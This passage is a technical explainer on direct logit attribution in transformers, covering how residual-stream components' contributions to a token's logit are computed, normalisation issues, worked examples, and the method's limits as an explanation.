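# Direct logit attribution: counting the votes of a transformer's components, and where the count misleads

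## What is added up when a transformer predicts the next token?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. DLA splits the logit of a chosen token into a sum, with one term for each part of the network that contributed to it. These terms are like votes. For example, one part might raise the score of "Mary" by 2 while another lowers it by 0.5. DLA belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks into parts that people can understand.

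The split is possible because a transformer builds its output by addition. Following one prompt through a model shows what the terms of the sum are.

### From a prompt to the logits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary", since John is the one giving.

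The model first splits the prompt into tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, mostly English words. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, partly to keep their prompts aligned. This also simplifies the analysis, because each logit belongs to one token and a two-token name would take two predictions.

The model then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. GPT-2 adds another vector for each token's position. In the largest GPT-2 model these vectors have 1,600 entries. Each position in the prompt now has its own vector, which the layers modify one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, as does much of the later literature.

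The residual stream is a running total that starts as the embedding. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its output to that total. A later layer can undo an earlier addition only by adding its negative. Anything that adds a vector to the stream counts as a component, whether it is the embedding, an attention head, a whole MLP layer or one neuron.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. A head works in three steps:

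1. At every position $j$ it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector $v_j$.
2. At the position $i$ that is to receive information, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and they cover only position $i$ and the positions before it. They come from a comparison of two further vectors, a query computed at $i$ and a key computed at $j$.
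3. It multiplies $r_i$ by a second matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$.

When $A_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that the head attends to position $j$. In the example, the last position, the word "to", matters because the model predicts the next token from the stream there. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the late layers, which they named Name Mover Heads, that attend from this position to "Mary" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

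Software usually stacks the vectors $r_i$ from all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's vector by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. So each head's output is a term in the sum, and an analyst can extract it without approximation.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the attention heads in each layer and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream, so the MLP's output is itself a sum over neurons.

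After the last layer the model rescales the stream, in the final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the logit of $t$ is the dot product of $u_t$ with the rescaled stream. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\text{logit}_{t'}}}$$

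Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ to the power of their logit difference. Across 100,000 prompts of the Mary-and-John kind, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the prompts. The right name's mean probability was only 49%, because words other than the two names took up much of the rest.

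### Why the logit splits

Write $e$ for the embedding at the last position, $a_h$ for the output of attention head $h$ there, and $m_l$ for the output of the MLP in layer $l$. The final residual stream is then

$$x = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l$$

For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The equation is exact, however complicated the computation behind each term. A head's attention weights depend nonlinearly on the outputs of earlier layers, but the model just adds the head's output vector to the sum.

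Leave the final normalisation aside for a moment. The logit of token $t$ is $u_t \cdot x$. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and it makes no difference whether one first adds up the vectors and then takes the dot product, or takes the dot product of each vector and then adds up the numbers:

$$u_t \cdot x = u_t \cdot e + \sum_h u_t \cdot a_h + \sum_l u_t \cdot m_l$$

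As a numerical example, suppose a transformer has one head, one MLP layer and a residual stream with only two entries, and the unembedding vector of "Mary" is $(2, 1)$.

| Component | Vector it adds | Dot product of that vector with $(2, 1)$ | Stream so far | Dot product of the stream so far with $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Attention head | (2, 1) | 5 | (3, 1) | 7 |
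| MLP layer | (−1, 3) | 1 | (2, 4) | 8 |

The contributions 2, 5 and 1 add up to 8, the logit that the complete stream gives.

The final normalisation complicates this. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which does four things to a vector $z$ with $d$ entries. It subtracts the mean $\bar z$ of the entries from each of them (centring). It divides by a scale factor $S$, the standard deviation of the entries. It multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain $\gamma$, and it adds a learned vector, the bias $\beta$:

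$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \bar z}{S} + \beta, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues conclude that all of these operations except the division are harmless. Centring removes one fixed direction from the vector, which is a linear operation. The gain is a fixed diagonal matrix. The bias does not depend on the prompt, so it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. An analyst can fold all three into the unembedding.

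The division is the exception because $S$ depends on the stream itself, and so on every component at once. To keep the arithmetic short, take RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes it for Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. RMSNorm has no centring and no bias. It divides by the root mean square of the entries, $S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$, and then applies the gain. In the made-up model, the stream $(2, 4)$ gives $S = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, and with a gain of one the logit of "Mary" falls from 8 to 2.53. Normalising each of the three vectors by its own scale would give contributions of 2.83, 3.16 and 0.45, which add up to 6.44. Dividing all three contributions by the complete stream's scale of 3.16 gives 0.63, 1.58 and 0.32, which add up to 2.53.

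DLA therefore records $S$ during the model's ordinary run and holds it at that value for every component. With the scale fixed, the normalisation is linear and the contributions add up again, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains for LayerNorm. Models also normalise the stream before each attention and MLP layer, but this is part of a component's computation. It affects the vector that the component writes, but the vectors still add up in the same way.

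Elhage and colleagues disliked the division enough to suggest that it might be worth training models with batch normalisation instead. This older technique uses stored estimates of the mean and variance when the model runs, so neither would depend on the prompt and the split would need no recorded scale.

### Changing a component instead of reading it

DLA analyzes the record of one ordinary run without changing it. Researchers use DLA alongside two techniques that intervene in the run, because these capture how the rest of the model responds to a change.

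Ablation replaces a component's output and then runs the rest of the model. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later layers may rely on a component's usual average. They instead averaged the component's output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

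Activation patching needs a second prompt, chosen for contrast. The researcher records an internal activation on one prompt and inserts it into the model's run on the other. Wang and colleagues did this with a group of heads that normally steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. They inserted activations from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, and the mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name.

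### Where the method came from

Direct logit attribution started from the logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). GPT-2 multiplies its last residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get logits. The logit lens applies the same readout to the residual stream after each earlier layer, as if the model had ended there. The result was sometimes nonsense in the very early layers, but a little later it tended to be a word of the right type, and it then settled on the final answer, often well before the last layer. In one plot, the input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive".

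The logit lens is applied to the whole stream at a given depth, while DLA is applied to what each component added. In the table above, the last column is a logit lens without normalisation and the third column is DLA without normalisation. Without rescaling, each can be calculated from the other. For example, the lens reading rises from 2 to 7 across the attention head because the head contributes 5. In a real model, the lens rescales the stream at each layer by that layer's own $S$, while DLA uses the final $S$ throughout, so the difference between two successive lens readings is no longer the contribution of the layer between them. The lens also cannot separate the contributions of two heads in the same layer, because it is applied after both have been added to the stream. A May 2021 update to nostalgebraist's post mentions a new notebook that looks at the contributions of the attention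 and MLP parts of each layer, which is a step towards DLA.

Elhage and colleagues made the change of object explicit in December 2021. They credited the logit lens with exploiting the same linear structure, but argued that the stream is not the basic thing to study, since it is only a sum of what many heads and neurons wrote. They worked with small transformers that have no MLP layers, and mostly set normalisation aside. A one-layer model of this kind is a product: embed the tokens, let the heads add to the stream, unembed. Multiplying the product out gives a sum over paths from input to output,

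$$W_U W_E + \sum_h W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and each head's term also carries that head's attention weights. The first term is the path that skips the heads. It can only use the current token to predict the next one, and it often captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". The other terms run through one head each. With a second layer, paths through two heads appear as well.

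DLA keeps only the last step of this expansion. It takes the vector that a component wrote on a given prompt and projects it onto the unembedding, regardless of which earlier components supplied the input. Elhage and colleagues did this for a head that copies repeated text, on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and called the result the head's "logit effect".

Wang and colleagues used the same projection as a check in their work on GPT-2 small. They had already found the Name Mover Heads through path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only chosen connections between components. They then took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two names and compared it with the head's attention to those names. The two quantities had a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples, which supports the reading that these heads copy the name they attend to.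 Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that the dot products are not properly scaled because they leave out the final LayerNorm. Their attempts to include it were complicated and gave similar plots.

The operation was in use before it had this name. Wendler's short note *Direct logit attribution* (2024) writes the logits as the unembedding of a head's output plus the unembedding of everything that the later layers compute from it, and calls the first part the direct effect. Papers from 2026, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, credit the method to both Elhage and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The name is still not used consistently. McGrath and colleagues project each layer's output separately with the scale fixed, which is direct logit attribution, but they call it the logit lens.

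Recent work applies the method to components of different sizes, depending on the question. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) treats each layer's whole update as one component, and in one example the contributions add up to within 0.04 of the exact logit difference of 4.31. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies* splits each head's contribution into one part per source token, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions in the prompt. The paper totals these parts over stretches of text to compare how much two sources of input contribute to the next token. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses heads and MLP layers as components to study how models pick a label from examples in the prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in the margin between two labels, and 46 account for 80%.

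## How is each component's vote calculated?

Let $c$ be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. In a model with LayerNorm, the component's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$, or its vote for $t$, is

$$\text{vote}_t(c) = \frac{u_t \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (c - \bar c)\big)}{S}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean of the entries of $c$, $\gamma$ is the gain of the final normalisation, $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of $t$ and $S$ is the scale factor of the complete final stream. With RMSNorm the subtraction of $\bar c$ drops out. The calculation goes as follows:

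1. Run the model once on the prompt. Store every component's output at the last position, the scale factor $S$ and the logits.
2. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract from each output the mean of its own entries.
3. Multiply each output by the gain, entry by entry.
4. Take the dot product with $u_t$ and divide by the stored $S$.
5. Add the model's constant terms and check that the total equals the logit from step 1.

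An answer that takes several tokens needs a separate count for each token, at the position from which the model predicts that token. Some researchers count votes only for the first token.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) points out that a vote only approximates the direct effect of removing a component, because the calculation holds $S$ at its stored value, whereas removing the component would change $S$ too.

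Only step 1 runs the model, so the method takes little compute. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores whole answers for quality and helps to train chatbots. Calculating the contributions of all its layers took about 10 seconds for a pair of answers. Patching its 64 attention and MLP layers one at a time took about 30 minutes.

### A worked example

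A made-up model has a residual stream with two entries, a final RMSNorm with a gain of one, and a vocabulary of three tokens. The prompt is "The capital of France is". The unembedding vectors are $(5, 0)$ for "Paris", $(0, 5)$ for "Rome" and $(0, 0)$ for a third token. Four components write to the stream at the last position: the embedding adds $(1, -1)$, head A adds $(4, 0)$, head B adds $(0, 3)$ and the MLP layer adds $(2, -1)$.

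The final stream is their sum, $(7, 1)$. Its scale factor is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{7^2 + 1^2}{2}} = \sqrt{25} = 5$$

so the normalised stream is $(1.4, 0.2)$. The dot products with the three unembedding vectors give logits of 7, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 99.7%.

To calculate head A's vote for "Paris", we take the dot product of $(4, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, which is 20, and divide it by 5 to get 4. We calculate the other votes the same way.

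| Component | Output | Vote for "Paris" | Vote for "Rome" | Vote for the third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Each column adds up to the model's logit. Head A supplies more than half of the logit for "Paris", and head B seems to have nothing to do with it.

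### Constant terms and the sum check

Real models contain constants that this example lacks. The bias $\beta$ of a final LayerNorm adds $u_t \cdot \beta$ to the logit of token $t$. The model adds it after the division, so the analyst should not divide it by $S$. Some unembeddings add a further bias $b_t$ for each token. The full sum is then

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c \text{vote}_t(c) + u_t \cdot \beta + b_t$$

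GPT-2 also adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to the output of every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each MLP bias can be counted as part of its layer's output, but an attention bias belongs to no particular head. A count by head in GPT-2 small therefore needs 12 rows for the attention biases in addition to its 157 terms.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) leaves out the attention and MLP biases because they carry no information about the input. This makes sense for comparing components, but the remaining votes then add up to more or less than the logit. Anyone who drops the biases should first check that the votes sum to the logit with them included, since this is the only check on the rest of the calculation.

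A common way to fail the check is to measure $S$ on the wrong vector. Suppose that in the example the software returns the final stream after normalisation, $(1.4, 0.2)$, and the analyst mistakes it for the stream before normalisation. Its root mean square is 1, so the analyst uses $S = 1$. The votes for "Paris" are then 5, 20, 0 and 10, which add up to 35, but the model's logit is 7.

The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why a chat model often uses a word that the prompt forbids, contained a mistake of this type. Its logit lens applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. Rana corrected this and several other errors, reran every experiment, and added automatic checks, including one that confirms that the attribution terms sum to the final logit.

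How closely the total should match the logit depends on numerical precision. Rana ran the main experiments in a 16-bit number format and the checks in a 32-bit one. In the 16-bit format, the same prompt gave slightly different next-token probabilities depending on how Rana batched the prompts. The median difference was 0.003 and the largest was 0.18, so comparing the total with the logit from the same run is safer. A gap too large to be rounding error suggests a missing term. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, which studies small transformers, mentions only the gain and the standard deviation of LayerNorm and says that its contributions "approximately reconstruct" the logit. Omitting the centring or the bias would be enough to produce such a gap.

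The check can't detect whether the analyst has swapped the stored outputs of two heads, because the swap doesn't change the total. A correct total also doesn't show that the votes explain the behaviour.

### Models that normalise a layer's output

In GPT-2 and most later models, each layer normalises its input and adds its output to the stream unchanged. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also apply an RMSNorm to the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it. The normalised output enters the sum, so an analyst who stores the output before this step gets votes on the wrong scale, and the sum check fails.

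The extra RMSNorm complicates the split by head, because it acts on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. As with the final normalisation, the analyst records the layer's own scale factor $S_l$ and holds it fixed. Head $h$ then adds the vector $\gamma_l \odot a_h / S_l$ to the stream, where $\gamma_l$ is the gain of the extra RMSNorm. The votes add up again, but each one now depends on two recorded scales.

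Votes are harder to calculate in older designs. The original BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, normalises the stream itself after every addition. This rescales everything that earlier components wrote, so the final stream is not a plain sum of their outputs. Chen and colleagues restrict their method to models that normalise a layer's input, and note that BERT's layout would need a different decomposition.

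Some models also change the logits after the unembedding. The Gemma 4 models apply a softcap, a nonlinear function that compresses large values, and *Sparse Readout Prism* left them out of one of its comparisons for this reason. The votes add up to the logit before the softcap, but after the cap neither a single logit nor a difference between logits splits exactly into votes, because the cap acts on each logit separately.

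### Splitting a vote further

A component's vote is a sum, and the analyst can choose how finely to split it. The formulas below use RMSNorm to keep them short. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) collects the formulas for heads, neurons and source positions.

An MLP layer's vote splits by neuron. If neuron $k$ has activation $n_k$ and output vector $o_k$, its vote is

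$$\text{vote}_t(k) = \frac{n_k \; u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot o_k)}{S}$$

Suppose the MLP layer in the example has two neurons. One has activation 2 and output vector $(1.5, 0)$, so it adds $(3, 0)$. The other has activation 1 and output vector $(-1, -1)$, so it adds $(-1, -1)$. Together they add $(2, -1)$, as before. Their votes for "Paris" are 3 and −1, which partly cancel to give the layer's vote of 2. Votes can cancel like this at any level, so a small vote from a layer doesn't mean that its parts are inactive.

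An attention head's vote splits by source position. With attention weight $A_{ij}$ and value vector $v_j$, the part from position $j$ is

$$\text{vote}_t(h, j) = \frac{A_{ij} \; u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot W_O v_j)}{S}$$

In the example, head A might put half its attention on "France" and half on "capital". If the vector $W_O v_j$ is $(6, 0)$ for "France" and $(2, 0)$ for "capital", the head's vote of 4 for "Paris" consists of 3 from "France" and 1 from "capital".

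By the time a late head reads the stream at "France", earlier layers may have moved information from other words there. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, the total for a stretch of text therefore includes everything the heads read from its positions, even information that came from elsewhere in the prompt. The paper also leaves out the final normalisation, so its totals are not on the scale of the model's actual logits.

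Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a third way to split. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to approximate an activation vector by a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction, called a feature, matches a concept that people can recognise. Applied to a component's output, it gives

$$c = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

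where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on this prompt, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The vote of feature $i$ is $f_i \, u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot d_i) / S$. The constant and the error need votes of their own, or the total will not match the component's vote.

Nadaf gives the equivalent for reward models. A reward model has one weight vector $w_r$ in place of a language model's unembedding, and its reward is a sum of dot products with $w_r$ plus a bias. The dot product of $w_r$ and $d_i$ depends only on weights, so an analyst can list the features that would raise the reward before running any prompts. The prompt affects only how strongly each feature is active. Nadaf had not yet tried this on an actual reward model and names it as the next priority.

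*Sparse Readout Prism* applies an SAE to the other side of the dot product, splitting the tokens' unembedding vectors into shared features, because a token such as "bug" has one unembedding vector for all its meanings. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, gives "bug" a score 20.37 higher than "insect". The features account for 20.43 of this gap and the error term for −0.06, and the leading features concern software defects. Since a vote is linear in both vectors, an analyst can split it by component and by unembedding feature at once.

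The accuracy varies a good deal between cases. The paper counts a logit difference as covered if the features alone give the right sign and miss by less than half the true value. Across six models, between 72% and 81% of the differences passed, and for the rest, a list of features without the error term would be misleading.

### What is a vote relative to?

The votes for "Paris" in the example were 1, 4, 0 and 2. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a logit has no natural zero point, and a vote of 0 does not necessarily mean that the component had no influence.

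In the example, adding the vector $(-5, 0)$ to all three unembedding vectors changes them to $(0, 0)$ for "Paris", $(-5, 5)$ for "Rome" and $(-5, 0)$ for the third token. The logits become 0, −6 and −7, each 7 lower than before, so the probabilities stay the same. But every component's vote for "Paris" is now zero, because the unembedding vector for "Paris" is zero.

Raw votes therefore depend partly on an arbitrary feature of the weights. Two alternatives avoid the problem.

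The first is to centre the logits by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary from each one. McGrath and colleagues do this whenever they measure a layer's effect on the most likely token. Chen and colleagues get the same result by subtracting the mean unembedding vector from $u_t$ before taking dot products. This differs from the centring inside LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of one vector's entries. In the example, the mean unembedding vector is $(5/3, 5/3)$, and head B's vote for the average token is 1. Its centred vote for "Paris" is $0 - 1 = -1$.

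The second alternative is to count votes for a logit difference. The analyst picks a rival token $r$ and replaces $u_t$ in the formula with $u_t - u_r$. Any constant added to both logits cancels, so centring has no effect. Ferrando and colleagues call this method direct logit difference attribution.

| Component | "Paris", raw | "Paris", centred | "Paris" over "Rome" | "Paris" over the third token |
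|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Head A | 4 | 2.67 | 4 | 4 |
| Head B | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| MLP layer | 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 4.33 | 6 | 7 |

Head B looks neutral in the raw count but strongly against "Paris" in the comparison with "Rome". Both numbers are correct because head B doesn't lower the logit of "Paris" but raises the logit of "Rome" by 3, and the two tokens compete for probability. Ranked by size of vote, head B is last in the raw count but tied for second with the MLP layer in the comparison.

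Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious word. Among questions where the model would have given that word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the last MLP layer's vote for the word averaged +12.4 when the model used it anyway and +9.7 when the model avoided it. The last attention layer's vote averaged −0.8 and −1.2, respectively.

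These are raw votes. If the MLP layer raised the logits of thousands of other words by a similar amount, that part of the vote did not affect the answer, and the figures do not show how much of the 2.7-logit gap is specific to the forbidden word. Rana's patching experiments measured probabilities, which avoids this ambiguity, but they replaced the whole stream or the attention output, not the MLP output. The claim that the late MLP layers push harder towards the forbidden word in failures rests on the raw votes. Centred votes would have been better evidence.

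Centring has a weakness of its own. Chen and colleagues justify it by saying that the centred vote measures how much a component raises the token's probability. This is only roughly true. If a component changes the logits by small amounts $\delta$, the change in the token's log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p_t \approx \delta_t - \sum_{t'} p_{t'} \, \delta_{t'}$$

The sum is a mean that weights each token by its probability, whereas the vocabulary mean weights all tokens equally, however unlikely they are. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a component that raises only the answer's one serious competitor barely moves the vocabulary mean, so its centred vote is close to zero even if it matters a lot for the answer. Centring captures some of head B's opposition in the example because the vocabulary has only three tokens. In GPT-2 it would capture almost none.

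A logit difference shows this opposition clearly if the analyst picks the right rival token, because the rival determines what the count explains. When Wang and colleagues studied the prompts about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, they compared the two names. Any contribution that raised both names equally cancelled out, such as that of a component that only made names in general more likely. Their count could explain why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicted a name rather than "the" or "him". The second question would need a different rival, and other components would probably rank highest.

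Ferrando and colleagues similarly point out that methods for tracing a prediction back to input words mix several reasons for it, including grammar and meaning, unless they compare the prediction with a rival. Choosing a rival with the same grammatical role removes the contribution of grammar. For a set of similar prompts, it seems best to fix the rival in advance. The model's second choice changes from prompt to prompt, so using it as the rival would make an average over many prompts mix different comparisons. For open-ended text where no rival stands out, centred votes seem best.

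Reward models have no vocabulary and so no rival tokens, but the same issue comes up. Their training depends only on the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer, so adding a constant to every score would not affect it. Nadaf therefore reports each component's contribution to the difference between the two scores as well as to a single answer's score.

### Why probabilities do not split

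Researchers usually care more about probabilities than logits, but they can't use the votes to say that head A added a certain number of percentage points to "Paris", because the softmax is not linear.

The odds of one token against another are $e$ to the power of their logit difference, so each component's vote on that difference multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In the example, head A multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by $e^4 \approx 55$, and head B divides them by $e^3 \approx 20$. All four votes together give odds of $e^6$, or about 403 to 1.

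A component's effect on the probability depends on which votes have already been added. With all three logits at zero, every token has a probability of one third, and we can then add the four sets of votes one at a time. If head A's votes come first, they raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.33 to 0.96, a gain of 0.63. If they come after only the embedding's, the gain is 0.33. If they come last, it is 0.15, because the other components have already brought "Paris" to 0.84. Head A's vote is 4 in every case, but its share of the probability depends on the order, and heads in the same layer have no order.

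Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, accepts this dependence and takes the layers in order of depth. The method starts from the average of the hidden states over the prompt and moves in a straight line to the stream after one layer, then to the stream after the next, and so on to the end. Each layer is credited with the change in the token's probability at its stage, and the credits add up exactly to the total change. Nguyen derives this with integrals, but in the default version each layer's credit is just the token's logit-lens probability at that layer minus its probability at the previous layer the analyst included.

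Nguyen demonstrates the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model's tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". The top layer gets 0.59 of the probability for "anoi", and layer 12 gets 0.96 for "capital". The credits depend on which layers the analyst includes, because each included layer is also credited for any omitted layers just below it. That limits what one can conclude from a single credit, and the method doesn't separate heads or neurons. Nguyen proposes testing the credits by ablating the layers that receive the most, but reports no such test.

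### Another procedure with the same name

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses the term "direct logit attribution" for a different measurement. The paper studies a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numerical data. It defines direct logit attribution as patching one component out of the model and measuring how much the logit changes. This is an ablation, so the result includes the response of every later layer to the change, which a vote leaves out.

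Van Breda and Acar then rank the components by this measure, replace all of them with patched values, and restore the originals one at a time from the top of the ranking. For the "sin" operator, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all its components to perform well. They conclude that direct logit attribution mainly finds correlations and is poor at locating the parts a model needs.

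Their experiment provides little evidence about vote counts. They tested whether ablating components one at a time reveals which set of them is sufficient, and found that it does not. They could not have counted votes for these components, which belong to the model's encoder. The encoder processes the data points, and a separate decoder writes the formula. The encoder's components add nothing to the stream that the decoder unembeds, so they contribute nothing directly to the logits.

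## When does a count of votes explain an answer?

The votes for a token add up to its logit whether the model's answer is right or wrong, and whether or not anyone knows what the components do. The sum therefore can't show that an explanation is correct. A researcher who wants to explain an answer also has to say which inputs the main components respond to, and which tokens' logits they raise or lower. In such an explanation, many components each follow a partial rule that raises or lowers the logits of some tokens, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

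### Partial rules and single algorithms

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this form with an imaginary model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part of the model adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is a multiple of 2, and a separate part adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3. The model always subtracts 1.5 from that score.

| Number | Multiple of 2 | Multiple of 3 | Constant | Total for "true" |
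|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The model always answers correctly, although no part of it tests for divisibility by 6. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components directly raise the correct answer's logit, the components favour meaningfully different sets of tokens, and their sum favours the correct answer even where individual components do not. Two identical components would not qualify, because the second would only make the model more confident.

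A single step-by-step algorithm works differently. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. The model represents each number as an angle, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2. The model adds the angles with trigonometric identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. The explanation is this sequence of steps, and the model computes the sum before it raises any answer's logit.

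Even this model finishes with something like a vote, because it does the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. For numbers on a clock with $n$ hours, the score of a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

where $k$ is the speed of a circle. On the 12-hour clock, the circle with $k=3$ gives 2, 6 and 10 the same score, and the circle with $k=4$ can't distinguish 2 from 5, 8 and 11. Only 2 gets the full score from both.

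A vote count can describe the last step of either kind of model. It gives most of the explanation for the divisibility model, where the answer exists only in the total. For the clock model, it leaves out the main part, which is how the model computed the sum that all the circles use.

### Rules, margins and errors

A list of votes explains an answer when it meets three conditions. The researcher must know the rule behind each main vote. The components with known rules must account for most of the margin, the logit difference between the answer and its strongest rival. And the rules should let a person predict which new inputs the model will get wrong.

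The last requirement matters because a wrong description of a rule can fit every correct answer. Suppose the part of the divisibility model that handles 3 actually responds to numbers whose digits add up to 3, 6 or 9. It then treats every multiple of 3 up to 36 correctly. But the digits of 48 add up to 12, so 48 gets a total of −0.5 and the model wrongly answers "false". A researcher who believed this part detects multiples of 3 would not expect the error. The votes for 48 add up to −0.5 under either description, so only a prediction made in advance can distinguish them.

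Knowing the rule a neuron follows also doesn't guarantee that the votes account for the margin. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small transformer to classify elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, by whether they have finitely or infinitely many rational solutions (rank 0 or rank 1). One neuron had an unusually clear rule. Its input weights followed almost exactly the same order as the weights in a formula that number theorists use to estimate the rank, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

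Konda then ranked the 512 neurons in the last MLP layer by how strongly their output weights affect the logit difference, and added up the top neurons' votes. With very few neurons, the total separated the two classes no better than chance. With 20 neurons, a randomly chosen curve from one class scored above a randomly chosen curve from the other 95.6% of the time. A classifier that Konda trained on the activations of 20 neurons reached 99.2%. One likely reason the total did poorly with very few neurons is that a neuron with a large output weight may have much the same activation on every curve, so its vote is large but doesn't help distinguish the classes. Konda also found that the model signals rank 1 mainly by the absence of votes for rank 0, which a list of the largest votes on a rank-1 curve would not show.

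### Names in GPT-2 small

The best-known vote count is for the prompts about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found Name Mover Heads, the main three of which are in layers 9 and 10, and two heads in layers 10 and 11 that vote against the right name.

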